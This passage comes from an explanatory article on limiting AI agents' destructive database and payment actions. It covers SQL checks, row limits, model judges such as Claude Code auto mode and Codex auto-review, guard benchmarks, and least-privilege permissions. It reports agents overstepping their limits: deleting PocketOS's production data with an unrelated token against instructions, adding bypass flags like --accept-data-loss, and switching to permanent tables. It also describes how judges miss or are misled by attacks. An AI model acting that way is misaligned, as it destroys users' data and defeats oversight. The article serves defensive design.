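The function parses the text using PostgreSQL's syntax rules and checks every statement, since one message can contain several, as in `SELECT 1; DROP TABLE customers`. It blocks a statement if SQLGlot recognised it only as an unknown command, if a `DROP` or `TRUNCATE` appears anywhere in its parsed tree, or if it contains a `DELETE` or `UPDATE` without a `WHERE` clause. If SQLGlot can't parse the text at all, it raises an error, and the calling software should block the text in that case too.

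Two recent systems for answering questions about company data use the SQLGlot library. The system in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (Ye, 2026) checks every parsed statement against a list of forbidden operations and a list of tables the agent may read, then tries a dry run if the database connection supports one. The system in *AgentNLQ* (Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses SQLGlot to catch faulty syntax. Prisma 8, a toolkit for connecting apps to databases, offers the rule about missing `WHERE` clauses as two ready-made settings, according to *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), an article from the toolkit's maker.

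A parse tree shows that a condition exists, but not how many rows meet it. For example, `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id > 0` has a valid `WHERE` clause but probably removes every customer.

### Counting the rows

A row limit runs the statement and looks at what happened. This is possible because databases support transactions, in which changes stay provisional until the software commits them. Before then, the software can roll the transaction back and undo the changes. In Python, with the psycopg library for PostgreSQL, a limit for `UPDATE` and `DELETE` statements could look like this:

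```python
import psycopg

def run_with_limit(conn, sql, limit=5000):
    with conn.transaction():
        rows = conn.execute(sql).rowcount
        if rows > limit:
            raise psycopg.Rollback()
    return "undone" if rows > limit else "done"
```

The software runs the statement in a transaction and reads how many rows the database reports as changed. If the count is 5,000 or less, the software commits the change. Otherwise it rolls the change back and can tell the agent that the statement would have removed, say, 60,000 rows, which is often enough to reveal the mistake.

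The function should receive only one statement at a time. If it receives several, it might read the count for only the first, and a `COMMIT` among them would make the changes permanent before the comparison. The tree check can enforce this limit before anything runs.

The software could instead count the matching rows with a `SELECT` and run the `DELETE` only if the count is small. But the data may change in between, and the agent may write a different condition the second time, whereas a count inside the transaction measures the statement that actually ran. The preliminary count is still useful, and a database rule could require one with the same condition before any `DELETE`. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) enforces such an order for an airline agent, which can cancel a reservation only if an earlier call has confirmed that none of its flights has been flown.

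Some systems limit how many rows a query may return. *ReToolSQL* (2026) sets the limit at 100 by default, and *Bootstrapping Semantic Layer from Execution for Text-to-SQL* (2026) sets it at 10,000. This prevents results that are too large for the model or the computer's memory to handle. Both systems are read-only, so they don't need a limit on how many rows a query may change.

### Seven statements

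The table below shows the results of applying all four checks, as written above, to seven statements an online shop's agent might produce. The shop has 40,000 customers and 60,000 orders, and about 3,000 login sessions expire each day. `tmp_totals` is a temporary table that the agent created for a calculation. In the last statement, the agent was supposed to delete orders from before 2016 but typed 2061. An asterisk marks a wrong result.

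| Statement | Should it run? | Keywords | Regular expression | Parse tree | Row limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT * FROM drop_shipments` | yes | stops* | runs | runs | runs |
| `INSERT INTO notes VALUES (42, 'Delete from my order: red cable')` | yes | stops* | stops* | runs | runs |
| `DELETE FROM sessions WHERE expires_at < now()` | yes | runs | runs | runs | runs |
| `DROP TABLE tmp_totals` | yes | stops* | stops* | stops* | runs |
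| `DROP TABLE customers` | no | stops | stops | stops | runs* |
| `UPDATE customers SET plan = 'free'` | no | stops | stops | stops | stops |
| `DELETE FROM orders WHERE placed_on < '2061-01-01'` | no | runs* | runs* | runs* | stops |

The asterisks show which kinds of mistake each method can fix, but they can't serve as error rates, because the statements were chosen to separate the methods and a real agent would run many more like the routine cleanup. Checking a parse tree instead of keywords removes the errors about table names and quotations, but not the last one. `'2061-01-01'` is a valid date in a valid condition, so only the row limit catches it, when the database reports 60,000 deleted rows. A keyword search that blocked every statement containing "delete" would also stop this one, but it would block the daily cleanup of sessions too.

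The two `DROP` statements have the same grammar, so a check can't tell them apart from the parse tree either. PostgreSQL doesn't require the statement to indicate that a table is temporary. A check could recognise temporary tables by recording which ones the agent created with `CREATE TEMP TABLE` on the same connection, or the company could require a prefix such as `tmp_`. The prefix is easier, but a permanent table whose name starts with it would lose its protection.

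The row limit misses `DROP TABLE customers` because the database reports no row count for a `DROP`, and psycopg represents the missing count as −1, which is below any limit. `TRUNCATE` has the same problem. In MySQL, `DROP TABLE` also takes effect immediately, so it couldn't be rolled back even if the software detected it. The parse tree and the row limit therefore work best together. Combined, they misclassify one of these seven statements, the one involving the temporary table.

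### Choosing the number of rows

A row limit has similar weaknesses to a spending cap because both are thresholds. An agent that deletes 4,900 rows at a time never reaches a limit of 5,000, however many rows it deletes in total, and deleting in batches is a common way to clean up a large table. A daily total would catch this, just as it catches a long run of small refunds.

The right row limit depends on the table. If the session cleanup fails to run over a long weekend, the next run may have to delete 9,000 rows, which would exceed the limit. But the shop's table of shipping prices may have only 40 rows, and the agent could delete all of them and stay well under the limit. To protect small tables, the software could also limit the share of a table that a change affects, for example by undoing any change to more than 5,000 rows or more than a quarter of the table. Like comparing a refund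 with its order, this check needs information that isn't in the SQL statement, in this case the table's total row count.

The reported count can also be too low. In some databases, deleting a customer also deletes her orders. PostgreSQL counts only the rows in the table the statement names, so deleting 500 customers may also delete several thousand orders and still report a count of 500. Even an accurate count doesn't measure a change's importance, since an agent that cancels order 181 instead of order 118 changes only one row.

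The rows that a statement changes stay locked until its transaction ends. If a person must approve any deletion above the limit, and the software keeps the transaction open during the review, other programs cannot change those orders until the reviewer responds. The software should instead undo the deletion, show the reviewer the statement and the count, and run the statement again after approval. The second count may differ, so the software should compare it with the number that the reviewer saw.

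### Forbidden statements and permitted statements

Any check that reads SQL also needs a list of either the statements the agent may run or the ones it may not. Bogdanov and colleagues, who built *AgentNLQ* at the bank JPMorganChase, chose to list the forbidden ones. Their agent is meant to answer questions about data, so it has no reason to change any. The guardrail blocks nine types of statement: `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE`, `MERGE`, `CREATE`, `ALTER`, `DROP`, `TRUNCATE` and `REPLACE`. They say the agent is unlikely to produce one, but they don't report how often it did.

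The nine types cover the usual ways of changing a database but not all of them. `CALL`, for example, can run a stored procedure that deletes rows. A permitted list works like the AWS gateway's rules and blocks any statement that isn't on it. *ReToolSQL* and *Bootstrapping Semantic Layer from Execution for Text-to-SQL* both use one that allows only `SELECT` and `WITH`. If a permitted list omits a useful statement, the agent fails at a task and somebody notices, whereas a gap in a forbidden list may go unnoticed until data is missing.

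A permitted list still has to look at the whole statement. `WITH` gives a name to an intermediate result, which is usually harmless, but PostgreSQL also allows a deletion inside it. Programmers use this to move old rows to an archive:

```sql
WITH old AS (DELETE FROM sessions WHERE expires_at < now() RETURNING *)
INSERT INTO sessions_archive SELECT * FROM old;
```

A check that read only the first word would accept this as a query, but a search of the whole parse tree finds both a `Delete` and an `Insert`.

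The list can also be applied earlier, while the model is writing. *GRID* (2026) restricts which pieces of text the model can produce next, so an agent whose role permits only `SELECT` cannot write `DELETE`. The restriction also covers table and column names. This method requires control over how the model generates text, which a company that rents a model from a provider may not have.

Agents that only read data are the easy case for permitted lists. The shop's refund agent has to mark order 118 as refunded, which requires an `UPDATE`. Its list could pair each type of statement with a table:

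```python
ALLOWED = {("select", "orders"), ("update", "orders"),
           ("select", "sessions"), ("delete", "sessions")}
```

With this list, the agent can't drop or change the `customers` table, even if nobody foresaw that it might try. The list would also stop the deletion with the mistyped year, since it doesn't include deleting orders. But an agent whose job is to clear out old orders needs that permission, and the list then wouldn't stop a deletion with the wrong date. A shop can be stricter still by giving the refund agent a tool called `mark_refunded` that takes an order number and runs one fixed statement. The agent then writes no SQL, but it can't handle a request that the tool's designer didn't expect.

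A list of destructive statements can trigger a request for confirmation instead of a block. *AskDB* (2025), an agent for managing databases, asks the user to confirm twice before a `TRUNCATE` or `DROP`. This suits an administrator who sometimes needs to drop a table, provided the second request includes new information, such as the table's row count. Some developers instead restrict the database connection, as *SQL Query Engine* (2026) does with a read-only setting.

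Ye's experiment gives some idea of what such lists would stop. Four models answered questions about a warehouse of payment data in 6,416 runs. In half the runs, the agents' instructions listed forbidden operations, and a check applied the same list to every statement. The other half had neither. The agents without the list submitted 166 statements that would create, change or delete something, in fewer than 1% of their runs, while the agents with the list submitted none.

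This result supports the check less than it appears to, because the agents never tried a forbidden statement. The improvement came from the agents reading the rules. Ye separately confirmed that the check refuses each type of forbidden statement and allows an ordinary `SELECT`. The result doesn't contradict the experiments in which models under pressure broke their instructions, because the questions came from a data analysis benchmark and nobody was trying to mislead the agents.

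Many of the 166 attempts were also fairly harmless. One model, GLM, made 119 of them, all beginning with `CREATE TEMP` to store an intermediate result. If the aim was to prevent damage, blocking these would have been a false alarm, but probably a minor one, because a blocked agent could use `WITH` for the same purpose. GPT-5.6, which never attempted a write, often did this.

Two attempts did change the warehouse. In one, DeepSeek's model created a temporary table that disappeared at once, because the test software opened a new connection for every call. The model diagnosed the problem and switched to permanent tables. Each step was a reasonable response to the previous one, taken only to answer a question. Ye notes that keeping the connection open would probably have prevented both incidents. A rule against `CREATE` would also have prevented them, without anyone having to predict how they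 would happen.

### SQL that the agent didn't write

These checks don't help if the statement never passes through them, which is the problem with `npm run db:push`. Madden argues that most data loss caused by agents comes from a few commands that change a database's structure. Prisma sells tools for making such changes more safely, and Madden gives cases but no counts. In one case, an agent asked to change a single field dropped 87 tables because a settings file pointed to the production database.

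Some of these commands have built-in protection. Prisma's *Prototyping your schema* says that `db push` stops with an error if it expects to lose data, unless the user adds `--accept-data-loss`. Drizzle has a `--force` option that accepts all such losses automatically. Madden points out that the error messages often include the option that bypasses the check, and that an agent trying to finish its task may add it. Since version 6.15, when Prisma detects an agent, it blocks its most destructive commands until a human consents.

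A guardrail can do something similar from outside with Drizzle's `--explain` option, which prints the SQL that a push would run, without running it. The company's software could intercept the push, run it with `--explain` first, and pass the printed statements to the tree check. If they include a `DROP`, the software would hold the push for a person to review. It would also have to remove `--force` from the agent's command and recognise a push that a script runs under another name. Prisma 8 makes the inspection easier by labelling each planned change, and one of its labels is "destructive".

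Madden accepts that an agent with the database password can still bypass all of this. At the time of the July 2025 deletion, Replit used one database for preview, testing and production, heise online reports. It has since separated the development and production databases rather than rely on inspecting commands, so an agent that runs the wrong push during development should damage only test data.

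## The case for a model that judges each action

Suppose customer 42 asks the shop to delete her account, and the agent submits this statement:

```sql
DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 42
```

Suppose she had only asked the shop to stop sending her newsletters, and the agent submitted the same statement. Both statements have the same parse tree and delete one row, so the SQL checks described above allow both. Only her message shows that the second deletion is wrong. People who favor a model judge base their argument on pairs like this one.

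*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument with a payment example. If a user says "refund the person who sent me money last week", the agent should call `send_money`. If the user asked only for a summary of the inbox, the same call is theft. A rule written in advance has to permit the tool in both cases or forbid it in both. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) made the same argument earlier about deleting email, which may be right for clearing out trash but wrong for erasing sensitive messages.

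In *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026), one researcher went through all 45 attack tasks in two security benchmarks and found an innocent reason to do the same thing in every case. For example, someone moving $30,000 in transfers of under $10,000 could be trying to avoid scrutiny, or could be a home buyer moving a down payment within a daily transfer limit.

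The exercise doesn't show how common such pairs are in one company's work. The shop's refund agent has no good reason to drop the `customers` table, whoever asks, so a fixed rule works well there. If customers had to request deletion by pressing a button that leaves a record, a rule could check for that record too. The argument for a judge is strongest when people make requests in ordinary sentences.

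### What the judge reads and returns

A judge model receives the proposed call, some of the conversation and a written policy. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls after software has removed the agent's prose and the tool results. In the newsletter case, such a judge would receive the customer's message and the `DELETE`, which is enough to detect the mismatch.

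Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a similar feature. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's judge also reads tool results and the agent's visible updates, and can occasionally look things up itself. Access to tool results would matter for refunds, because a judge without the lookup for order 118 would have the customer's refund request but not the $80 price of the headphones.

The policy is in plain English. In Claude Code, a fixed part explains how to work out what a command really does and what counts as permission. For instance, the question "can we fix this?" doesn't authorise a change, and a request to clean up branches (parallel versions of a project's code) doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. The user or company can edit the lists of what to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reproduces some of the default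 entries. One blocks mass deletion of cloud storage. Another allows the agent to delete local files within the project, but not to irreversibly destroy files that existed before it started. A shop could write that the agent may delete a customer's record only if she asked to close her account, without listing every way she might ask.

The verdict can be a word or a number. In *FinVault*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) define a detector as a function that estimates the probability that an input is an attack and raises an alarm when the estimate reaches a threshold. With a number, the shop could allow refunds that score below 0.2, block those above 0.8 and hold the rest for a person. This only works if the scores are accurate probabilities, so that about 80% of the actions scored at 0.8 are harmful.

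Each verdict adds expense and delay, because a model has to read the context and write an answer while the agent waits. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of asking for a verdict. A judge that answered only yes or no wrote about two tokens (short pieces of text) per decision, while one that also had to set out the policy's requirements, its findings and its evidence wrote well over 300.

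The longer format also caused parsing failures. With the smaller of two models, the software couldn't read the verdict in at least 117 of 160 cases, and it blocked the action each time. These failures would look like caution in a count of blocked actions. When the researchers forced the model to follow a fixed output format, every verdict became readable.

### Fixed rules first, then the judge

Most of an agent's actions are harmless, so sending all of them to a judge would be wasteful. In a cascade, fixed rules settle the clear cases and pass the rest on:

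```python
def decide(call, conversation, policy):
    verdict = fixed_rules(call)      # "allow", "block" or "unsure"
    if verdict == "unsure":
        verdict = judge(call, conversation, policy)
    return verdict
```

In the shop, the rules could allow every lookup, block `DROP TABLE customers` and block any refund larger than the order. The judge would decide on refunds within the limits and on deletions of individual customer records.

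Claude Code's auto mode works this way. Rules allow tools that can't change anything, as well as edits to files inside the project, which a programmer can review and undo. Nearly everything else goes to the judge, which has two stages. The first stage outputs one token and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. The second stage reasons through an action only if the first flags it.

Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. The first stage alone would have stopped 8.5% of legitimate actions, but adding the second reduced this to 0.4%. The second stage also let more harmful actions through, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17% among 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

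*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The judge reviewed the other 720, which a person would otherwise have had to review, and denied 7. In four of those cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in three it stopped and asked the user.

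A cascade's weak point is that the judge can't correct a mistake in a call it never receives. In an independent stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios about running software systems, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Many of the risky changes were edits to project files, which the rules allowed without consulting the judge. The ambiguity makes 81% a poor estimate for everyday work, but the gap in the rules is a design flaw that would exist with any judge. If the shop's rules automatically allowed every refund under $50, the judge would never see a long run of $49 refunds.

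### General safety classifiers in FinVault

FinVault, published in January 2026, is a less encouraging test for models used as guards. Yang and colleagues built 31 simulated financial workplaces, such as a loan office and a bank's desk for international transfers. Each has a database that the agent can change, so the researchers could check whether an attack had actually caused a forbidden approval or payment. They defined 107 weaknesses based on real regulatory violations and attacked each in eight ways, including invented emergencies, impersonated officials and claims that the system was in test mode. They added 107 legitimate requests to the resulting 856 attacks.

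Three guard models were then used to distinguish the attacks from the legitimate requests. LLaMA Guard 3 and 4 are safety classifiers from Meta, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard is an OpenAI model that applies a policy the developer supplies.

| Guard | Attacks caught | Legitimate requests flagged | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 4 | 61.10% | 29.91% | 718 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 37.38% | 43.93% | 877 |
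| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.07% | 12.15% | 1,496 |

None of these would be usable alone. LLaMA Guard 3 flagged a larger share of legitimate requests than of attacks, which is worse than chance. If 2% of requests were harmful, as in the earlier example of 1,000 refund calls, only about one in 25 of the requests LLaMA Guard 4 flagged would be harmful.

These results don't count much against a judge that knows the task and the policy, because the guards weren't set up that way. The two LLaMA Guards sorted conversations into 14 general categories of unsafe content, such as non-violent crime, specialised advice and privacy. In one attack, somebody posing as a colleague says that the preliminary checks on a loan of 1.5 million yuan are complete and asks the agent to finish the approval. The message sounds harmless, but the applicant earns 15,000 yuan a month and the bank lends at most 15 times that,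 or 225,000 yuan. A guard needs the lending rule and the applicant's income to recognise the attack. Conversely, a legitimate question about investments could fall under "specialised advice", which may explain some of the false alarms.

GPT-OSS-Safeguard did receive a financial policy, but it was a generic one with six categories, such as fraud and unauthorised operations. Jing and colleagues later tested the same model with more specific information. In each of their 50 scenarios, the requested action stays the same while the permission to take it changes. For example, a refund is allowed while an employee's authority to issue it is active and forbidden after a manager has revoked it. The judges received the policy and the evidence about who had permission. GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Qwen3.5-27B, a general-purpose model, made no mistakes on 160 test cases, half of them forbidden. Qwen3Guard,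 which uses fixed categories of unsafe content like the LLaMA Guards, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions.

The policy explains only part of the improvement from 22% to a perfect score, because in the second test nobody was trying to deceive the judges and they had the relevant evidence in front of them. A good policy also isn't enough for every model. NVIDIA's Nemotron had the same policy and allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden actions. On a harder set of 1,215 requests under formal access rules, GPT-OSS-Safeguard wrongly refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests, while Qwen3.5-27B made only 11 errors across the whole set.

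### The developers' own figures

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published error rates for the judges in their programming agents. Anthropic measured its judge's 17% miss rate on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic's judge also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but treated weak evidence as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

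OpenAI compared its judge's decisions with users' approvals on a sample of actions from the company's own use, and the judge approved 99.1% of the actions. It caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped. For prompt injection, OpenAI's headline figure is 99.3%, which covers only running hostile code, stealing secrets and uploading data. The figure is 90.2% when it includes destructive deletion and data tampering, the categories closest to destructive SQL. Trębacz and colleagues say that the judge allowed most of the missed cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

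Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares a model judge with the obvious alternative, human reviewers. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode stopped 89%. After 50 or more requests, the testers stopped only about 5%. They worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so programmers protecting their own data would probably do better. Still, the study suggests that if a spending cap sends dozens of refunds a day to the same reviewer, that reviewer may approve bad ones.

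The same article reports that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The judge explains only a little of this result, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded just 0.09% of the time without it. Tests by Apollo Research, a safety company, are more informative about the judge. Apollo inserted attacks into records of real coding work, and the judge missed 12% of them. It missed 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public.

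All of these figures come from programming agents, whose users usually have authority over the work. *Ajar* (2026) found that auto mode allowed every call it tested that the user's own message had asked for. That is reasonable when a programmer asks for a change to her own project. But a customer who asks for a refund would receive the money herself, so her request can't settle whether she is owed it. Siu and colleagues similarly say that checking who gave an instruction helps against commands hidden in a document, but not against a genuine user who asks for something she shouldn't have. A model that judges refunds therefore has to apply the shop's policy to the customer's request. This is closer to the situation in FinVault, and the developers' figures don't show how well the model would do it.

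### Judges that are inconsistent or misled

The main objection to a model judge is that nobody can be sure what it will decide. Willison remains unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection because they are "non-deterministic by nature", and he prefers a sandbox that uses fixed rules to limit access to files and network connections.

Jing and colleagues' results show how much a judge's answers can vary. They ran a small judge, Qwen3.5-9B, three times on the same 80 forbidden requests, with some randomness in its word choice. It allowed 3 of them the first time, none the second and 14 the third. The larger Qwen3.5-27B allowed 1, 0 and 2. A better model therefore helps, and so does turning the randomness down, although a customer who rephrases her request may still get a different answer. Defenders of judges can also point out that a fixed rule can be consistently wrong, since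 one that allows single-row deletions will let the agent delete the newsletter customer's account every time.

The judge also reads text that an attacker may have written. Anthropic therefore removes tool results, where planted instructions usually arrive. It also removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't argue for its own action. In the company's tests, putting this material back made the judge worse at spotting overeager actions. But the customer's messages have to stay, and in a refund dispute they might mislead the judge.

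Adding a second judge is another possible remedy, but it can block many permitted requests. When Jing and colleagues required both Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-Safeguard to approve each of the 1,215 requests, the pair avoided Qwen3.5-27B's one wrongful approval but refused another 171 permitted requests.

An agent could also keep trying variations until the judge approves one. Auto mode stops the agent after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, and returns control to the user. Anthropic has added categories of action that the judge should never approve, even at the user's request, including sending secrets outside the company. A model still has to recognise that an action belongs to one of them, so this is less certain than a rule in code.

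Tiffany and colleagues use a model earlier in the process, to read the user's request and write a policy for that task before the agent opens any email or web page that could contain an attack. Ordinary code then enforces the policy. For the request to refund last week's sender, the agent must first list the transactions, and can then send money only to someone listed there, in the amount shown. Even if an attacker controlled the agent completely, these policies would rule out 93–95% of the attacks in one benchmark and 62–85% in another with longer tasks. This approach suits a personal assistant whose user is trusted. In a shop, the request comes from the customer, so the policy would also need to include the shop's own rules.

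The developers don't claim that their judges are secure against a determined attacker. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead its judge into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems to ever provide firm guarantees. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, August 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

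## The case for limits inside the database and the payment system

A check on tool calls has to predict what another system will do with the call, and the text of a `DELETE` or of `npm run db:push` may not show how much data the command will delete. People who favor limits inside the database and the payment system argue that these limits don't need such a prediction, because those systems work out the effect of every request in order to carry it out. A limit there covers every request from the agent's account, regardless of its wording or which tool or script sent it.

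Supporters of limits inside the database and the payment system rely mainly on least privilege and on reversible deletion, which lets people undo mistakes that the agent's permissions allowed. They often cite an April 2026 deletion in which both safeguards were missing.

### PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS founder Jer Crane described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

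The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. A credential didn't match, and the agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It needed an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway's API a single command, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's identifier. Nine seconds later, the production data was gone, along with the backups on the same volume. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

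The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

The command contained no SQL, so a SQL check would have had nothing to examine. A search of the agent's shell commands for "delete" would have matched `volumeDelete`, but the agent could have sent the same request from a script. The agent also had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked.

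Crane says that every Railway token could do everything, but Railway disputes this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's version of events, Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace, and for one project or a single environment within it, as well as narrower permissions for outside apps. The token at PocketOS had the widest access. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave a token more access than the work required. A token for staging alone would probably have prevented the deletion. But the three kinds of token limit only where they can be used, so none can be restricted to managing domains, as Crane thought his was.

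Reports differ on how much data PocketOS recovered. Techzine wrote that data from the past few months could not be fully recovered, which matches Crane's first post. Later accounts describe a fuller recovery. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data, and he said this took 30 minutes after its chief executive, Jake Cooper, found out. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. Railway keeps offsite copies in case of disaster, and the agent's call had made the ordinary backups look unavailable on Railway's dashboard. Neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper makes clear whether Railway used the offsite copies or the ordinary backups, but a copy survived the call, and PocketOS didn't know this for about two days.

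Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. Railway knew this, since an employee told another customer so in the help-forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, about a deletion eleven days before the one at PocketOS. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48 hours to the API (*Changelog #0288*, 2026).

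Crane had asked for a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself. Typing the volume's name, one of his suggestions, wouldn't achieve that because an agent can type it, but approval by text message or email might. The advantage of a delay is that automated programs can keep using the API without a person present.

Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper, called the incident "an access control failure" in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*. His company sells access control, but the facts support him. The agent's bad guess destroyed data only because the token had permission to delete it.

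### Permissions in a database

In PostgreSQL, a new account can't read or change existing tables until an administrator grants it permission. The account for the shop's refund agent could look like this:

```sql
CREATE ROLE refund_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO refund_agent;
GRANT UPDATE (status) ON orders TO refund_agent;
```

The agent can read orders and change their status. If it sends `DROP TABLE customers`, `DELETE FROM orders` or an `UPDATE` that changes an order's price, PostgreSQL returns an error. Nobody has to list the forbidden statements or detect obfuscated versions of them. An agent that only answers questions about orders needs only the `SELECT` permission.

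The agent's database account must not own the tables, because an owner can drop them regardless of its grants. The app's own account usually owns every table, so limiting grants doesn't protect the tables from an agent that connects through it.

AWS gives similar advice in two September 2026 security bulletins about connectors, programs that let an agent send SQL to a database. Each connector checked SQL statements to restrict the agent to reading data, but outside researchers had found ways around both checks. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) calls the MySQL connector's read-only mode "a best-effort safeguard" and says that the effective boundary is the MySQL account's permissions. For the PostgreSQL connector, AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) recommends a dedicated account with minimal permissions, so that the database enforces the boundary "regardless of what SQL reaches it". AWS still recommends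 keeping the statement check as a second layer.

An account that looks read-only can have other privileges. AWS warns against connecting as a PostgreSQL superuser, which can read stored credentials and end other users' sessions. For MySQL, it advises granting the `FILE` privilege, which lets an account read and write files on the server, only if the agent needs it. AWS also suggests forcing read-only transactions for the PostgreSQL account. The agent can switch off the usual setting for this, `default_transaction_read_only`, in its session, so the account's privileges matter more.

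Administrators can also restrict an account to certain rows. Suppose the agent that typed 2061 instead of 2016 when deleting old orders has its own account with this rule:

```sql
GRANT SELECT, DELETE ON orders TO cleanup_agent;
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY old_orders ON orders TO cleanup_agent
  USING (placed_on < '2016-01-01');
```

PostgreSQL now applies the condition whenever this account queries or deletes orders. The statement with the mistyped year deletes only orders from before 2016, as intended, and so does a bare `DELETE FROM orders`.

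Turning on row-level rules hides every row in a table from any account that has no rule of its own, unless that account owns the table, so the refund agent would need a rule too. Superusers bypass the rules entirely, and so do deletions that spread from one table to another. If deleting a customer also deletes her orders, an agent with permission to delete customers can remove recent orders that it couldn't delete directly.

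### Undoing a permitted deletion

Least privilege doesn't help with a deletion that the agent has permission to make, such as the account of customer 42, who only wanted to stop the newsletter. The shop can instead withhold the `DELETE` permission and let the agent mark a customer as deleted:

```sql
GRANT SELECT, UPDATE (deleted_at) ON customers TO support_agent;
```

The shop's software hides customers who have a date in the `deleted_at` column, and a nightly job under a different account removes them after, say, 30 days. If customer 42 complains within that time, the shop clears the date and her account returns. The drawbacks are that every query has to leave out the hidden rows, and a customer who wants her data erased has to wait a month.

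Delayed deletion has caused other problems for Railway's users. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a user couldn't install a replacement service because the deleted volume still counted towards a storage limit. Restoring a volume can also fail. The user in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* reattached a volume before its deletion date but couldn't access the data. It was only development data, and the user may have missed a step, but a company should test its ability to restore deleted data before relying on it.

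Separate backups are the last protection. They have to be out of reach of any credential the agent could find, unlike the backups on PocketOS's volume. Backups also go out of date, so a shop that makes one copy a night can lose a day's orders. In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the backups restored only part of the data. The developer using the agent had given it unlimited rights.

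### Limits on payments

The methods companies have long used to control employees' spending also work for agents. A card issuer can decline charges above a set amount or from the wrong kind of merchant. A prepaid account can't pay out more than it holds unless the provider allows overdrafts. If the shop put $1,000 a day into a separate account for refunds, two simultaneous $80 payments could not take the total to $1,060, because the provider deducts both from one balance. Once the money runs out, though, legitimate refunds fail until somebody adds more. Payment providers also generally enforce one of the shop's most useful rules already, that a refund can't exceed the original charge.

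A provider may also know which payments are scheduled. Dakota, a payment company, counts these against an agent's budget for the period in which they fall due. A check that added up only completed payments would overstate the remaining budget. Dakota also requires an overall ceiling before a customer adds a payee to an agent's list. Without that ceiling, each payee would have a separate budget, and an agent could spend $1,000 across ten payees with caps of $100 each.

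Newer systems attach the limits to the payment credential. Stripe's shared payment tokens let an agent pay a seller without revealing the buyer's card number. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* explains that each token specifies a seller, a maximum amount and an expiry time, and that the agent can revoke it. An $80 token for the headphones shop therefore doesn't work at another shop or for a $90 charge. *The Shared Payment Granted Token object* shows that Stripe records both the maximum and how much the seller has already charged. Once a token has expired or reached its limit, the payment fails.

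The agent sets the token's spending limit, which is supposed to match the purchase total. This protects the buyer from a seller who overcharges or someone who steals the token, but if the model picks the wrong total, the limit will also be wrong. To restrain the model, the developer would have to set the limit in ordinary code, based on an amount the buyer approved.

Stripe's tokens are still fairly new. The lenders Affirm and Klarna announced in March 2026 that they would use them, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). Stripe's documentation labelled the tokens a private preview in June, while *Shared Payment Tokens*, by Lago, a billing company that accepts them, described a public preview in July.

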